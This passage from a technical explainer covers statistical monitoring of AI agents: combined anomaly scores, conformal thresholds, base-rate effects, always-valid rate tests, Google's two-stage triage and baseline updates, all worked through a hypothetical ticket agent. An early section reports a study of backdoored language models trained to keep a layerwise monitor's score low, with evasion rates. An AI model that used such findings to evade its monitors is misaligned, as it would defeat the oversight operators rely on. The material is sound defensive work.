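*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) shows how shrinkage can help in practice. A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers. To monitor a model, the method measures how these numbers change from one layer to the next just before the model starts its reply. It standardises each change against 200 normal prompts and combines the changes into one score per layer. It then converts the layer scores to z-scores and combines them using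 a Mahalanobis distance with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. The models have 28 to 48 layers, so 200 examples would give a shaky estimate of the covariance between layers without shrinkage.

Min and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The detector missed fewer than 1 per cent of triggered prompts on two of the four models. On the other two, it missed an average of 1.3 and 4.2 per cent. These averages exclude one backdoor per model that affected replies even to prompts without the trigger, and including it raises them to 6.8 and 9.4 per cent.

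Min and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10 per cent but got 12.5 to 15.7 per cent. This happened even though they had removed each example from the covariance estimate before scoring it, to avoid the bias towards small distances. So shrinkage made the score usable with 200 examples, but the threshold was still inaccurate.

The results also include a case of dilution. For one backdoor, a single layer distinguished triggered from clean prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.989), but the combined score missed 10 per cent of triggered prompts. Combining the layers did make the detector harder to evade. When Min and colleagues trained backdoors to keep the score low, a version that monitored only one layer missed 35 to 98.5 per cent of triggered prompts. When this training pressure was strong, the combined score missed 4, 16.5 and 76.5 per cent for three backdoors.

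This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model from a provider usually don't have. The experiments also scored single prompts to fairly small models, so they don't show how well the method would work over a long run with many tool calls.

### One score or several detectors

*agentnorm* keeps its five scores separate. Its developers argue that an engineer can tell from a combined score that something is wrong but not what, which they need to know to decide whether to wake somebody up, revoke a credential or ignore the alert. Javitz and Valdes rejected factor analysis, a statistical technique, partly because it would turn simple measures into combinations that nobody could interpret. This concerned them because most alerts are false, so security staff spend much of their time finding out why an alert occurred.

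Separate detectors can also catch deviations that others miss. In a synthetic test, agentnorm's developers added three extra copies of normal calls to each run. The check on the order of calls caught 93.6 per cent of these runs and the check on the number of calls caught 75.8 per cent, but the detectors together caught 98.7 per cent.

Separate detectors still need a combination rule. Raising an alert whenever any detector exceeds its own threshold is the maximum rule with a different scale for each feature. If five detectors are all just below their thresholds, there is no alert, even if that combination has never occurred before. Each threshold must also be stricter to limit the total number of false alarms.

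The main reply to agentnorm's developers is that a combined score can come with an explanation. This is easy for a mean of squares, because each feature contributes its own square to the total. In run A, the record count supplies 85 per cent of that total. How to divide the Mahalanobis distance is less obvious, because every feature affects how the others count. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, divide it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it, and show that this takes little computation.

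A feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which the squared distance changes when that feature is added to a set of the others. Features outside the set stay at their means. For z-scores this comes to:

φⱼ = zⱼ (ωⱼ₁z₁ + ωⱼ₂z₂ + … + ωⱼₖzₖ)

The ω values are the entries in row j of the inverse correlation matrix. As *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) notes, these contributions add up exactly to the squared distance. The table gives them for run A, together with a different measure, the number of standard deviations between each feature and the value that the other three would predict:

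| Feature | z-score | Contribution to D² | Deviation from the value predicted by the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 2 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Records returned, log10 | 4.94 | 78.8 | 8.2 |
| Distinct tools | 0 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Tokens | 0.5 | −3.1 | −3.2 |

The contributions answer the basic objection, because an analyst who sees them knows to look at the records. But they can also mislead. The number of distinct tools contributes 0, as any feature at its mean does, yet dropping this feature would reduce run A's squared distance from 78 to 58. The run is odd partly because the agent retrieved so much data without using more tools than usual, and only the last column shows this. An alert should therefore include both columns and the original values, since "3,000 records against a typical 32" is easier to act on than either column.

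Even when the combined score is broken down into contributions, some deviations need separate detectors because they need their own response. If the ticket agent changes the bank details of a customer who didn't write in, the operators will want to block the change whatever the other features look like. In a combined score, a short and otherwise routine run could offset that signal. Call counts, record counts and tokens are better suited to a combined score, because they all rise with the length of the ticket and mean little on their own.

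For the ticket agent, the best arrangement is probably to combine the features that depend on task size into a Mahalanobis distance, report each feature's contribution to it, and check separately for access to other customers' data and for tools the agent has never used. The operators then have to set three thresholds instead of one.

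## Setting the alert threshold

The alert threshold determines how many normal runs will raise an alert, and the ticket agent's operators need to know that number before they set the threshold. A common rule is to alert when a score is more than three standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about one normal run in 740 would exceed that limit, but combined scores rarely do.

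With four normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.83, so the rule of setting the limit three standard deviations above the mean puts it at 12.5. About 1.4 per cent of normal runs exceed that limit, ten times as many as operators would expect if they assumed the score was normally distributed. Skewed features can raise the rate further. If the score's distribution is unknown, the rule guarantees only that no more than 10 per cent of runs will exceed the limit.

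The problem also arises when developers fix the false-positive rate first and derive the threshold from it. In a synthetic test, *agentnorm* allowed its data-volume check to flag about 0.2 per cent of normal runs. Because result sizes had a long tail, the threshold was 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, rather than the 2.9 that a normal distribution would have given.

### Calibrating on held-out runs

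A safer way to set the threshold is to score a calibration set of normal runs that weren't used to build the baseline, and count how many score above each candidate threshold. The ticket agent's 300 baseline runs are unsuitable for this because they score lower than new runs would.

Suppose the operators collect another 999 normal runs, and the tenth-largest squared distance is 19. (The ticket agent's figures in this section are again invented.) A threshold of 19 would flag the nine calibration runs that score above it, just under 1 per cent of the total. The textbook cutoff of 13.3 would flag 28 of the 999 runs.

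This threshold is an empirical quantile. A conformal p-value reaches almost the same result and comes with a guarantee. It takes the rank formula from the baseline section and applies it to the anomaly score, with n calibration runs:

p = (1 + number of calibration runs that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The system alerts when p is no larger than the target false-positive rate α. None of the 999 runs reached run A's distance of 78, so run A gets p = 1/1,000 and raises an alert when α is 1 per cent. If 61 of them reached run B's distance of 9.4, run B gets p = 62/1,000 and doesn't raise an alert.

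For a new normal run, the guarantee is:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α

The new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. The new run is then equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten is 1 per cent. Independent runs from an unchanging agent and workload are exchangeable, but *ConfHit* (2026) points out that the scoring method must also be trained without the calibration data.

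The argument holds whatever the shape of the distribution. It doesn't guarantee that the score detects anything, since random numbers would give the same false-positive rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a wrapper for almost any outlier detector, needed because detectors don't supply a threshold with a known error rate.

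Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator matters most when the sample is small. With 50 calibration runs and a 2 per cent target, operators might set the threshold at the second-largest score, because one run in 50 exceeds it. But a new normal run has a 2/51 chance of exceeding that score, or 3.9 per cent. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the largest score, which reduces the chance to 1/51, or just under 2 per cent.

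*ConformalGuard* (2026) compared ways of setting thresholds for language models that classify text, for instance as phishing or safe. The non-conformal methods missed a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one based on Claude overshot it by 3 points. The conformal method stayed within the target. The test conditions were favourable, because the test data came from the same distribution as the calibration data.

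A new model or a product launch can make new runs differ from the calibration runs, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which checks robots for signs of failure, kept false alarms at 8 to 9 per cent in simulation, close to its target. When several things changed at once, the rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent, even though the monitor updates its threshold as it runs.

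The guarantee also applies only to the average across all kinds of task. If half the tickets are password resets and half are billing disputes, an overall rate of 1 per cent could mean 0.1 per cent for resets and 1.9 per cent for disputes. Operators who want 1 per cent for both need a separate calibration set for each.

### How many calibration runs

With n clean runs, a p-value can't fall below 1 / (n + 1), so a threshold that only 0.2 per cent of normal runs exceed needs about 500 clean runs. If agentnorm has fewer, it sets the threshold at the highest score in the calibration set and warns that the false-positive rate will be above the target. With 75 runs, a new normal run has a 1/76 (1.3 per cent) chance of exceeding that score, more than six times the target rate. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* had only five calibration runs from real robots, too few for even a 10 per cent threshold,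 so it reports no false-alarm rate for them.

These are minimum numbers, and a threshold that rests on a single extreme run is unreliable. The conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have collected, but they have only one. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result for how the actual false-positive rate varies between sets. If the score is continuous and the runs are independent, it follows a beta distribution:

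false-positive rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k),  k = α(n + 1), rounded down

For a 1 per cent target, this gives:

| Calibration runs | Threshold | Actual false-positive rate in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest score | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 10th-largest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 100th-largest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A stricter target needs proportionally more data for the same relative precision. The ticket agent's operators would need about 5,000 runs at a target of 0.2 per cent to match the precision they get from 999 runs at 1 per cent.

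Operators who can't collect more runs can raise the threshold instead. With 999 runs, raising it from the tenth-largest score to the sixth-largest gives about 93 per cent confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 1 per cent. Bates and colleagues develop a similar correction that covers every possible threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration runs and 90 per cent confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Both adjustments make the detector miss some abnormal runs it would otherwise have caught.

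More data won't help if the score takes only a few distinct values. *PrefixGuard* (2026) trained 48 versions of a monitor that warns when a language-model agent is about to fail, with a false-alarm limit of 10 per cent. In testing, 25 of them never raised an alert. Too many successful calibration runs had reached the highest risk level, so to stay within the limit, no alert could be raised even at that level. In an earlier version of the experiment, a rounding error caused scores that tied with the threshold to count as alerts, which inflated the false-alarm rate in several cases.

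### Sharing a false-positive budget

A false-positive budget is the share of normal runs that operators will allow to trigger an alert. Agentnorm's developers prefer setting the threshold from this budget to choosing the one that maximises a statistical measure of accuracy, because operators can plan around a rate such as one false alert per 200 clean runs. If the agent does 10,000 runs a day and the operators can check 20 false alerts a day, their budget is 0.2 per cent.

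All the detectors have to share this budget. If five independent detectors each flag 1 per cent of normal runs, the share flagged by at least one is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Five detectors that each flag 1 per cent of normal runs will together flag 5 per cent if they never flag the same run, and less if they overlap. Giving each detector a fifth of the 1 per cent budget keeps the total within 1 per cent, however much they overlap. When agentnorm did this, its detectors together flagged 0.7 per cent of 2,400 normal synthetic runs, so the division was slightly stricter than necessary.

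To use the whole false-alarm budget, operators can calibrate the detectors jointly. For each calibration run, they record the smallest p-value from any detector, then set the threshold so that 1 per cent of these values fall below it. This also avoids estimating a 0.2 per cent quantile for every detector.

Some checks have no threshold to adjust. In the earlier example, 6 of the ticket agent's 300 baseline runs changed somebody else's account. A check that alerts on every such change would flag 2 per cent of normal runs, which is twice a 1 per cent alert budget. The operators would have to either narrow the check, perhaps by excluding accounts the customer is authorised to manage, or accept the extra alerts because the possible harm is serious.

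Some alerts don't need to interrupt anyone. AWS warns that treating every anomaly as equally urgent leads teams to ignore real problems. NIDES had several alert levels, each with its own false-positive rate. Javitz and Valdes suggested that a security officer might ignore the lowest levels and receive only those that produced about three false alerts a day.

### When harmful runs are rare

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose the ticket agent does 10,000 runs a day, one of them harmful, and the score flags 90 per cent of harmful runs and 1 per cent of normal ones. An average day then produces 0.9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of alerts are correct. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take about 25 hours.

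Bayes' theorem gives the general formula, where π is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate:

P(harmful | alert) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Perfect detection would hardly help, because the share of correct alerts would rise only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. The false-positive rate matters far more. The table keeps detection at 90 per cent, which is optimistic because a higher threshold usually misses more harmful runs:

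| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right | Fewest calibration runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8% | 999 |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% | 11,111 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90% | 99,999 |

If one run in 10,000 is harmful, an alert has an even chance of being right only when the false-positive rate is near 0.009 per cent. Calibrating a threshold to that rate takes at least 11,111 runs. A busy agent produces that many in little more than a day, but there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of them is harmful. With a calibration set of this minimum size, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so a single undetected harmful run could determine it. The operators should read the highest-scoring traces before they accept the threshold.

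Axelsson made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* in 2000. He imagined a small installation that generates a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of alarms would be correct if detection were perfect, and 58 per cent if it were 70 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be correct even with perfect detection, and he expected that nobody would then care about the alarms.

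Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests and found several detectors whose false-positive rates were ten to a thousand times too high. He assumed the number of intrusions, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of industrial plant operators. These suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Later systems may do much better. *Facade* (2024) describes a detector of insider threats at Google and claims an "extremely low false positive rate", although the detector monitors access to company resources rather than the runs of AI agents.

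A score that is nearly useless for finding a rare attack can still be good at finding a common fault. If the ticket agent gets stuck or skips a step in one run out of 100, the same 90 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false positive rate produce 90 correct alerts and 99 false ones a day.

### Scores that depend on one another

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret unless it specifies whether it counts steps or runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) looks for the steps that contributed to an agent's failure. It sets its threshold from the scores of individual steps in held-out successful runs, which controls the share of normal steps flagged. If the ticket agent's operators used this method with a 1 per cent target, and each run had 20 independent steps, about 18 per cent of normal runs would contain at least one flagged step.

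Scores within a run usually aren't independent. If the system recomputes the anomaly score after each call, each score includes most of the same behaviour as the one before, so one large lookup can keep the score above its threshold for the rest of the run. To control the false-positive rate per run, operators can take the highest score from each calibration run and set the threshold from those maxima.

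NIDES, which scored human users, had the same difficulty. A user who generated 1,000 audit records in a day received 1,000 overlapping scores. Javitz and Valdes distinguished the share of normal records that exceed the threshold from the chance that a normal user exceeds it at least once in an average day. Multiplying that daily chance by the number of users gives a rough estimate of the security officer's workload, but NIDES implemented only the rate per record. It notified the officer only when the alert level changed, to avoid sending too many messages.

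### Checking the alert rate after every run

Operators may also watch the share of runs that raise alerts. If it rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the agent may have changed even if no single run looks alarming. Operators could test after every run whether the share is significantly above 1 per cent. A single test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each repetition.

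Agentnorm's developers simulated 20,000 streams of 10,000 runs each, all with a constant alert rate of 1 per cent. The question was how many streams would ever produce a false alarm about the rate:

| Test | Streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Binomial test, once, after run 10,000 | 4.3% |
| Binomial test after every run | 34.9% |
| The same, starting after 100 runs | 29.8% |
| Normal approximation after every run, starting after 30 runs | 44.2% |
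| Always-valid test after every run | 3.1% |

One possible fix is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent among all the planned tests, as with the detectors. With 10,000 tests, each would get a significance level of 0.0005 per cent. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that this correction reduced false alarms from three statistical detectors over 30 days of monitoring but also made them less sensitive.

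An always-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operators look. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the formal requirement that this chance be at most α over the whole life of the monitor. Agentnorm's version, RateAlarm, works like a series of bets against the claim that the alert rate is still 1 per cent.

A simplified version bets that the rate has risen to 2 per cent. It starts with a capital of 1, which doubles after each run that raises an alert and shrinks by a factor of 0.98 / 0.99 after each run that doesn't. If the true rate is 1 per cent, the average factor is:

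0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99) = 1

The capital therefore has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality limits its chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, so an alarm at 20 has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5 per cent. RateAlarm averages over bets on many rates because the operators don't know in advance how large a rise will be.

The protection comes at the cost of a slower response. In another agentnorm simulation, the alert rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, and the developers recorded the median number of runs between the change and the alarm:

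| Runs before the change | Ordinary test after every run | Always-valid test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 350 | 879 |
| 1,000 | 781 | 1,460 |
| 5,000 | 1,553 | 2,724 |

Both tests slow down after a long normal period, because the earlier runs are evidence that the rate is still 1 per cent. In the simplified version, 1,000 runs with 10 alerts reduce the capital to 0.04, and it has to grow from there to 20. The always-valid test needs more runs than the other test. An agent that does 10,000 runs a day completes the extra runs within hours, but at 20 tickets a day they would add between 26 and 59 days.

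The added delay depends on the test and the data. *What Changed?* (2026) reports no false alarms and only 20 per cent more delay for an always-valid test on its benchmark. Operators can restart the test each month to limit the effect of old data, but every restart brings a new 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

These tests make their own assumptions, which real data can violate. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used an always-valid monitor to decide when to adjust forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic. On exchangeable artificial data, it raised a false alarm in at most 1 of 60 trials. On real data, it raised an alarm in all 135 trials, though its stated error rate would have allowed about 7.

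Real changes in the data may explain some of the alarms, but not all of them. When Han and Qu ran the complete system on artificial data that never changed, it raised an alarm in all 60 trials. The forecasting errors fed to the monitor were therefore not exchangeable, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the system was responsible. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested two detectors on 180 forecasting streams. The detector that assumed successive scores were independent raised an alarm in all 180 streams, while one calibrated to allow for dependence did so in 144.

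Support tickets depend on each other less than successive forecasts do, but an outage can produce dozens of similar tickets and a cluster of alerts. The ticket agent's operators should first replay the test on several weeks of past normal runs in their original order. If the test raises alarms on those runs, its theoretical error rate doesn't apply to their agent.

### Google's two-stage triage

A system can handle more false positives if a person doesn't have to check each one. In two-stage triage, a statistical score that takes little compute selects unusual runs, and a language model reads only those. Google uses this approach in Agent Anomaly Detection, which it unveiled in April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*.

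Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of detection. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan all of an agent's sessions for outliers. A language model then examines the flagged sessions, gives a verdict and explains it. A final layer can look more closely at individual tool calls and their parameters. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't stop the first harmful call.

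In an example from Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule. The statistical layer flags the volume and repetition, and the language model classifies the activity as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports a critical finding with a probability of 95 per cent and suggests measures such as limiting the user's access to the tool.

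A second stage could remove most of the ticket agent's false alerts. The first stage passes on about 100 normal runs and 0.9 harmful ones a day. Suppose the language model clears 95 per cent of those normal runs and confirms 95 per cent of the harmful ones. That leaves about 5 false alerts a day, and the share of alerts that are right rises from 0.9 per cent to about 15 per cent. Overall detection falls from 90 to 85.5 per cent, because the language model wrongly clears 5 per cent of the harmful runs it reads.

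The operators could lower the first threshold to miss fewer harmful runs, but they would then call the language model more often. They would also need to measure the model's error rate on the runs the first stage selects. The normal runs in that group are the most unusual ones, so a model that wrongly flags 5 per cent of all normal runs may wrongly flag a larger share of these.

Google has published how the layers work, which threats they cover and what an agent needs to use them. Google Cloud's reference documentation defines a confidence score from 0 to 1 as the likelihood that a session contains a true anomaly. Neither that documentation nor the overview gives a false-positive rate, a detection rate or any test of the score's accuracy. The product was still in private preview when Help Net Security described it, so independent results may take some time.

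When harmful sessions are rare, it takes very strong evidence to justify a 95 per cent probability that a session is harmful. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, the evidence would have to be about 190,000 times as likely in a harmful session as in a normal one. A 95 per cent probability of a "true anomaly" is easier to justify if the term includes unusual but harmless sessions, but then operators can't use it to judge how likely harm is.

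Applications can block later tool calls when a finding's severity and probability exceed limits that the customer sets. Google is working on custom detectors that customers will be able to check against past traffic. Until customers have evidence from their own agents, they should record findings without blocking anything and have a person check them. If the probabilities are accurate, about 95 of every 100 findings rated at 95 per cent should be real.

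## Updating the baseline when normal behaviour changes

The ticket agent won't keep behaving as it did in its 300 baseline runs. Its operators will switch to a newer model, rewrite the prompt or add a tool, and customers will start to send different tickets. A legitimate change is a lasting change in normal behaviour that the operators intended or accept. Ordinary work raises alerts if the baseline isn't updated after such a change, but updating it after every change would also make faults and misuse count as normal.

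### How different changes appear in the score

A new model, prompt or tool usually causes a sudden change. The average z-score of a feature moves away from zero between one run and the next and stays there, and other features often shift at the same time. Operators can compare the date of the change with their list of releases.

A gradual change has no such date. If tickets slowly become more complicated and the mean rises by 0.1 tool calls a week, no single week looks different from the one before. After ten weeks the mean is 7 instead of 6, and the share of runs with more than 12 calls has risen from 0.13 to 0.6 per cent. (The ticket agent's figures in this section are again invented, and the calculations assume normal distributions.)

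When an agent's behaviour follows a regular cycle, alerts cluster at the same points in each cycle. Suppose the agent works five days a week and the weekend's backlog makes Monday's tickets harder, so that runs average 8 calls on Mondays and 5.5 on other days. The overall mean is still 6 and the overall standard deviation still 2, but about 1 per cent of Monday's runs exceed 12 calls, compared with 0.01 per cent on other days. Mondays need a separate baseline. Updating a single baseline faster makes the clustering worse, because it adapts to the lower counts later in the week and is then too low on Monday.

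A shift in the mix of tasks can look like a change in the agent even when the agent handles each type of task as before. In the earlier example, password resets took 4.5 calls on average and billing disputes 7.5, and each made up half the work. If billing disputes rise to 80 per cent, the overall mean rises to 6.9. The average z-score then becomes 0.45 against the overall baseline but stays at zero against a separate baseline for each ticket type, so the operators only need to correct the baseline for the new mix. AWS similarly distinguishes between changes in an agent's inputs, changes in how its outputs depend on those inputs, and falling quality, and warns that teams who confuse these will fix the wrong thing.

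### An upgrade, day by day

Suppose the operators give the ticket agent a new model that checks its work more often. The mean number of tool calls per run rises from 6 to 9, and the standard deviation stays at 2. The alert limit is still 12 calls, three standard deviations above the old mean. Before the upgrade, 0.13 per cent of runs exceeded it, and now 6.7 per cent do. At 10,000 runs a day, that is about 670 alerts instead of 13.

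The baseline in this example ages with a half-life of 30 days, so a run from 30 days ago counts half as much as one from today. The table follows the baseline after the upgrade, assuming a long history and a steady number of runs per day:

| Days since the upgrade | Baseline mean | Standard deviation | Lower limit | Upper limit | New runs above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 12 | 6.7% |
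| 7 | 6.4 | 2.3 | below 0 | 13.3 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 15 | 0.13% |
| 90 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 15.3 | 0.08% |
| Baseline from new runs only | 9.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.13% |

After 30 days, old and new runs have equal weight and the alert rate is back where it started, but the baseline mean is still 1.5 calls too low. The alert rate fell because the detector became less sensitive. Mixing the two versions widened the spread to 2.5, and the limit rose to 15, half because of the higher mean and half because of the wider spread. A run that gets stuck and makes 14 calls would have raised an alert before the upgrade but no longer does.

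A clean baseline for the new model would, by coincidence, also give an upper limit of 15, but the mixed history sets the lower limit too low. A run that gives up after one call is four standard deviations below the new model's mean. Its z-score against the mixed history is only −2.6, so it isn't flagged.

Mixing versions also distorts the correlations that a Mahalanobis distance relies on. Suppose two features are uncorrelated within each version, and the upgrade raises both by 1.5 standard deviations. In a history drawn equally from both versions, the two features have a correlation of 0.36.

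### Choosing an update policy

The operators could handle the upgrade in several ways, and the alert rate afterwards depends heavily on which they choose:

| Policy | Alert rate after 7 days | Alert rate after 30 days | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 6.7% | 6.7% | Alerts on ordinary work don't stop |
| Rolling window of 30 days | 0.8% | 0.13% | Mixed history for a month |
| Ageing with a 30-day half-life | 1.7% | 0.13% | Mixed history for several months |
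| Reset at each version | 0.13% once a new baseline is ready | 0.13% | Little or no history at first |
| Update after approval | 6.7% until approval | Depends on the reviewer | Staff time and delay |

A frozen baseline is the simplest option and gives a fixed point of comparison, but according to AWS, one frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". Freezing therefore suits a period of close observation, such as the first weeks of a new version, better than permanent use.

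A rolling window uses only recent runs, such as those from the last 30 days. Its great advantage is that 30 days after the upgrade, it contains only the new model's runs. However, the system has to store every value in the window so that it can remove old ones, and a short window may hold too few runs. At 20 tickets a day, a weekly window has 140. AWS recommends weekly windows for agents whose developers still change them often, and monthly or longer windows for stable agents, but gives no measurements to support these intervals. For an agent that runs rarely, the number of runs in the window matters more than the number of weeks.

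Exponential ageing never drops a run but keeps reducing its weight:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

The system can give recent runs more weight without storing the old ones. For each feature, it keeps the number of runs, the sum of the values and the sum of the squared values. With a 30-day half-life, it multiplies all three by 2^(−1/30), or about 0.977, every night and then adds the day's figures. It calculates the mean and standard deviation from these three totals.

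NIDES updated its profiles of computer users this way each night, and Javitz and Valdes considered 30 days an appropriate half-life. They preferred ageing to a window partly because it saved storage and computing time, and partly because they saw no natural boundary between a user's past and current behaviour that could set the window's length. The second reason is weaker for agents, because a release often marks such a boundary.

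A long half-life gives a precise baseline. At a steady workload, a baseline with a 30-day half-life estimates the mean about as precisely as a plain average over 87 days. It also keeps up with slow changes, but it handles sudden ones badly. If the ticket agent's mean rises by 0.1 calls a week, the aged mean trails it by about 0.6 calls, and the alert rate settles near 0.2 per cent.

Another way to write the same idea uses a smoothing factor α, which is the weight of the newest observation x:

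new mean = α x + (1 − α) × old mean

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − α)

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) sets the smoothing factor α to 0.08 in a system that monitors simulated employees, where each observation is a count of activity in one simulation step. This gives a half-life of about 8 observations and a mean only as precise as a plain average of 24. If the ticket agent's operators applied the same factor to single runs, the weight of past runs would halve in about 72 seconds at 10,000 runs a day, but in around ten hours at 20 tickets a day. A half-life borrowed from another system therefore means little until the operators convert it into their own agent's runs and days.

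Whether a baseline ages by time or by number of runs also matters when the agent is idle. NIDES aged its long-term profiles by the day, but it aged most of its measures of recent behaviour by the number of audit records so that they didn't decay over quiet nights and weekends. If a baseline ages by the day and the ticket agent does nothing for a month, the mean stays the same but the total weight of the past runs halves. The first runs after the break then shift the mean about twice as much as they would have before it.

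Resetting the baseline at each new version avoids mixing runs from different versions. *agentnorm* stores a separate baseline for every combination of agent and version, and treats a new prompt, model or set of permitted tools as a new version. This prevents a surge of alerts after each release, but each new version starts with no history to score against. If the ticket agent has a new version every week and handles 20 tickets a day, no version accumulates more than about 140 runs. The operators can add to the new version's history by replaying old tickets before the release. A reset also deletes the evidence that the new version differs from the old one, so they should compare the two baselines before discarding the old one.

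*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter reset when a provider releases a new model version. The company suspends the agent, discards the baseline, builds a new one in a validation run and puts the agent back to work only if it passes. This applies even to agents in the framework's first two tiers. The reason is that a baseline from a superseded model can give false alarms or, worse, a false sense that the monitoring still works. But the company loses the agent's work during the suspension, which seems excessive for a low-risk agent when the operators could run the old and new versions side by side.

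Under the last policy, the baseline changes only after a person has reviewed the new behaviour. Javitz and Valdes ruled this out for NIDES. They wanted profiles to update every day without human help, because a large installation might have thousands of users and no statistician. A company with ten agents and a release every few weeks has far fewer changes to review. It could let the baseline age automatically between releases and have a person approve the baseline change at each release, which is probably the best compromise for the ticket agent.

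Whatever the policy, a new baseline needs a new threshold, calibrated on runs of the new version.

### Detecting that a change has occurred

A policy that reacts to releases needs some way to notice changes nobody announced. The alert rate is a crude signal for this, because it counts only runs beyond the limit and ignores the many that have moved closer to it. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, uses every run. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. To detect a rise, it adds up z-scores after subtracting an allowance k from each, and never lets the total fall below zero:

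C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

The system raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects downward shifts.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, nine runs around the ticket agent's upgrade give:

| Run | Tool calls | z-score, old baseline | C |
|---|---|---|---|
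| 1 | 5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (first after the upgrade) | 9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 11 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The alarm comes six runs after the upgrade, although no run exceeded the old limit of 12 calls. The last zero, at run 3, also gives an estimate of when the change began, so the operators should look for something that happened between runs 3 and 4.

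If runs are independent and normal, these settings give a false alarm about once in 940 runs, or ten or eleven times a day for an agent with 10,000 daily runs. Raising h to 15 cuts that to about one in 21 million runs, or roughly one in six years. Detection would still be quick, because the sum grows by about 1 per run after the upgrade and would reach the limit after about 16 runs. In practice false alarms will be more frequent, because tickets aren't fully independent. The operators should also measure z-scores for CUSUM against a fixed baseline. If the baseline updates every night, part of the shift disappears from the z-scores before the sum can accumulate it.

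CUSUM requires a known baseline and a decision about which shift matters. ADWIN, which stands for adaptive windowing, needs neither. It keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways to split it into an older and a newer part. If the two means differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part. For values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, one version drops it when the difference exceeds:

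√[(2 / m) σ² ln(2 / δ′)] + (2 / 3m) ln(2 / δ′)

Here σ² is the variance of the whole window and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of values in its two parts. δ′ is the accepted error rate divided by the window size, which corrects for trying many splits.

Suppose the window holds 300 runs from before the upgrade, and the operators cap the count at 30 calls so that they can scale it and accept an error rate of 5 per cent. ADWIN then needs about 150 new runs to detect the rise from 6 to 9 calls, whereas CUSUM needed 6 runs. ADWIN is slower because its guarantee holds for any distribution within the capped range. Once it has dropped the old runs, though, the window contains only new ones, with a mean near 9 calls and a standard deviation near 2. This is convenient after an upgrade but risky when the change has another cause, because ADWIN discards the old baseline in either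 case.

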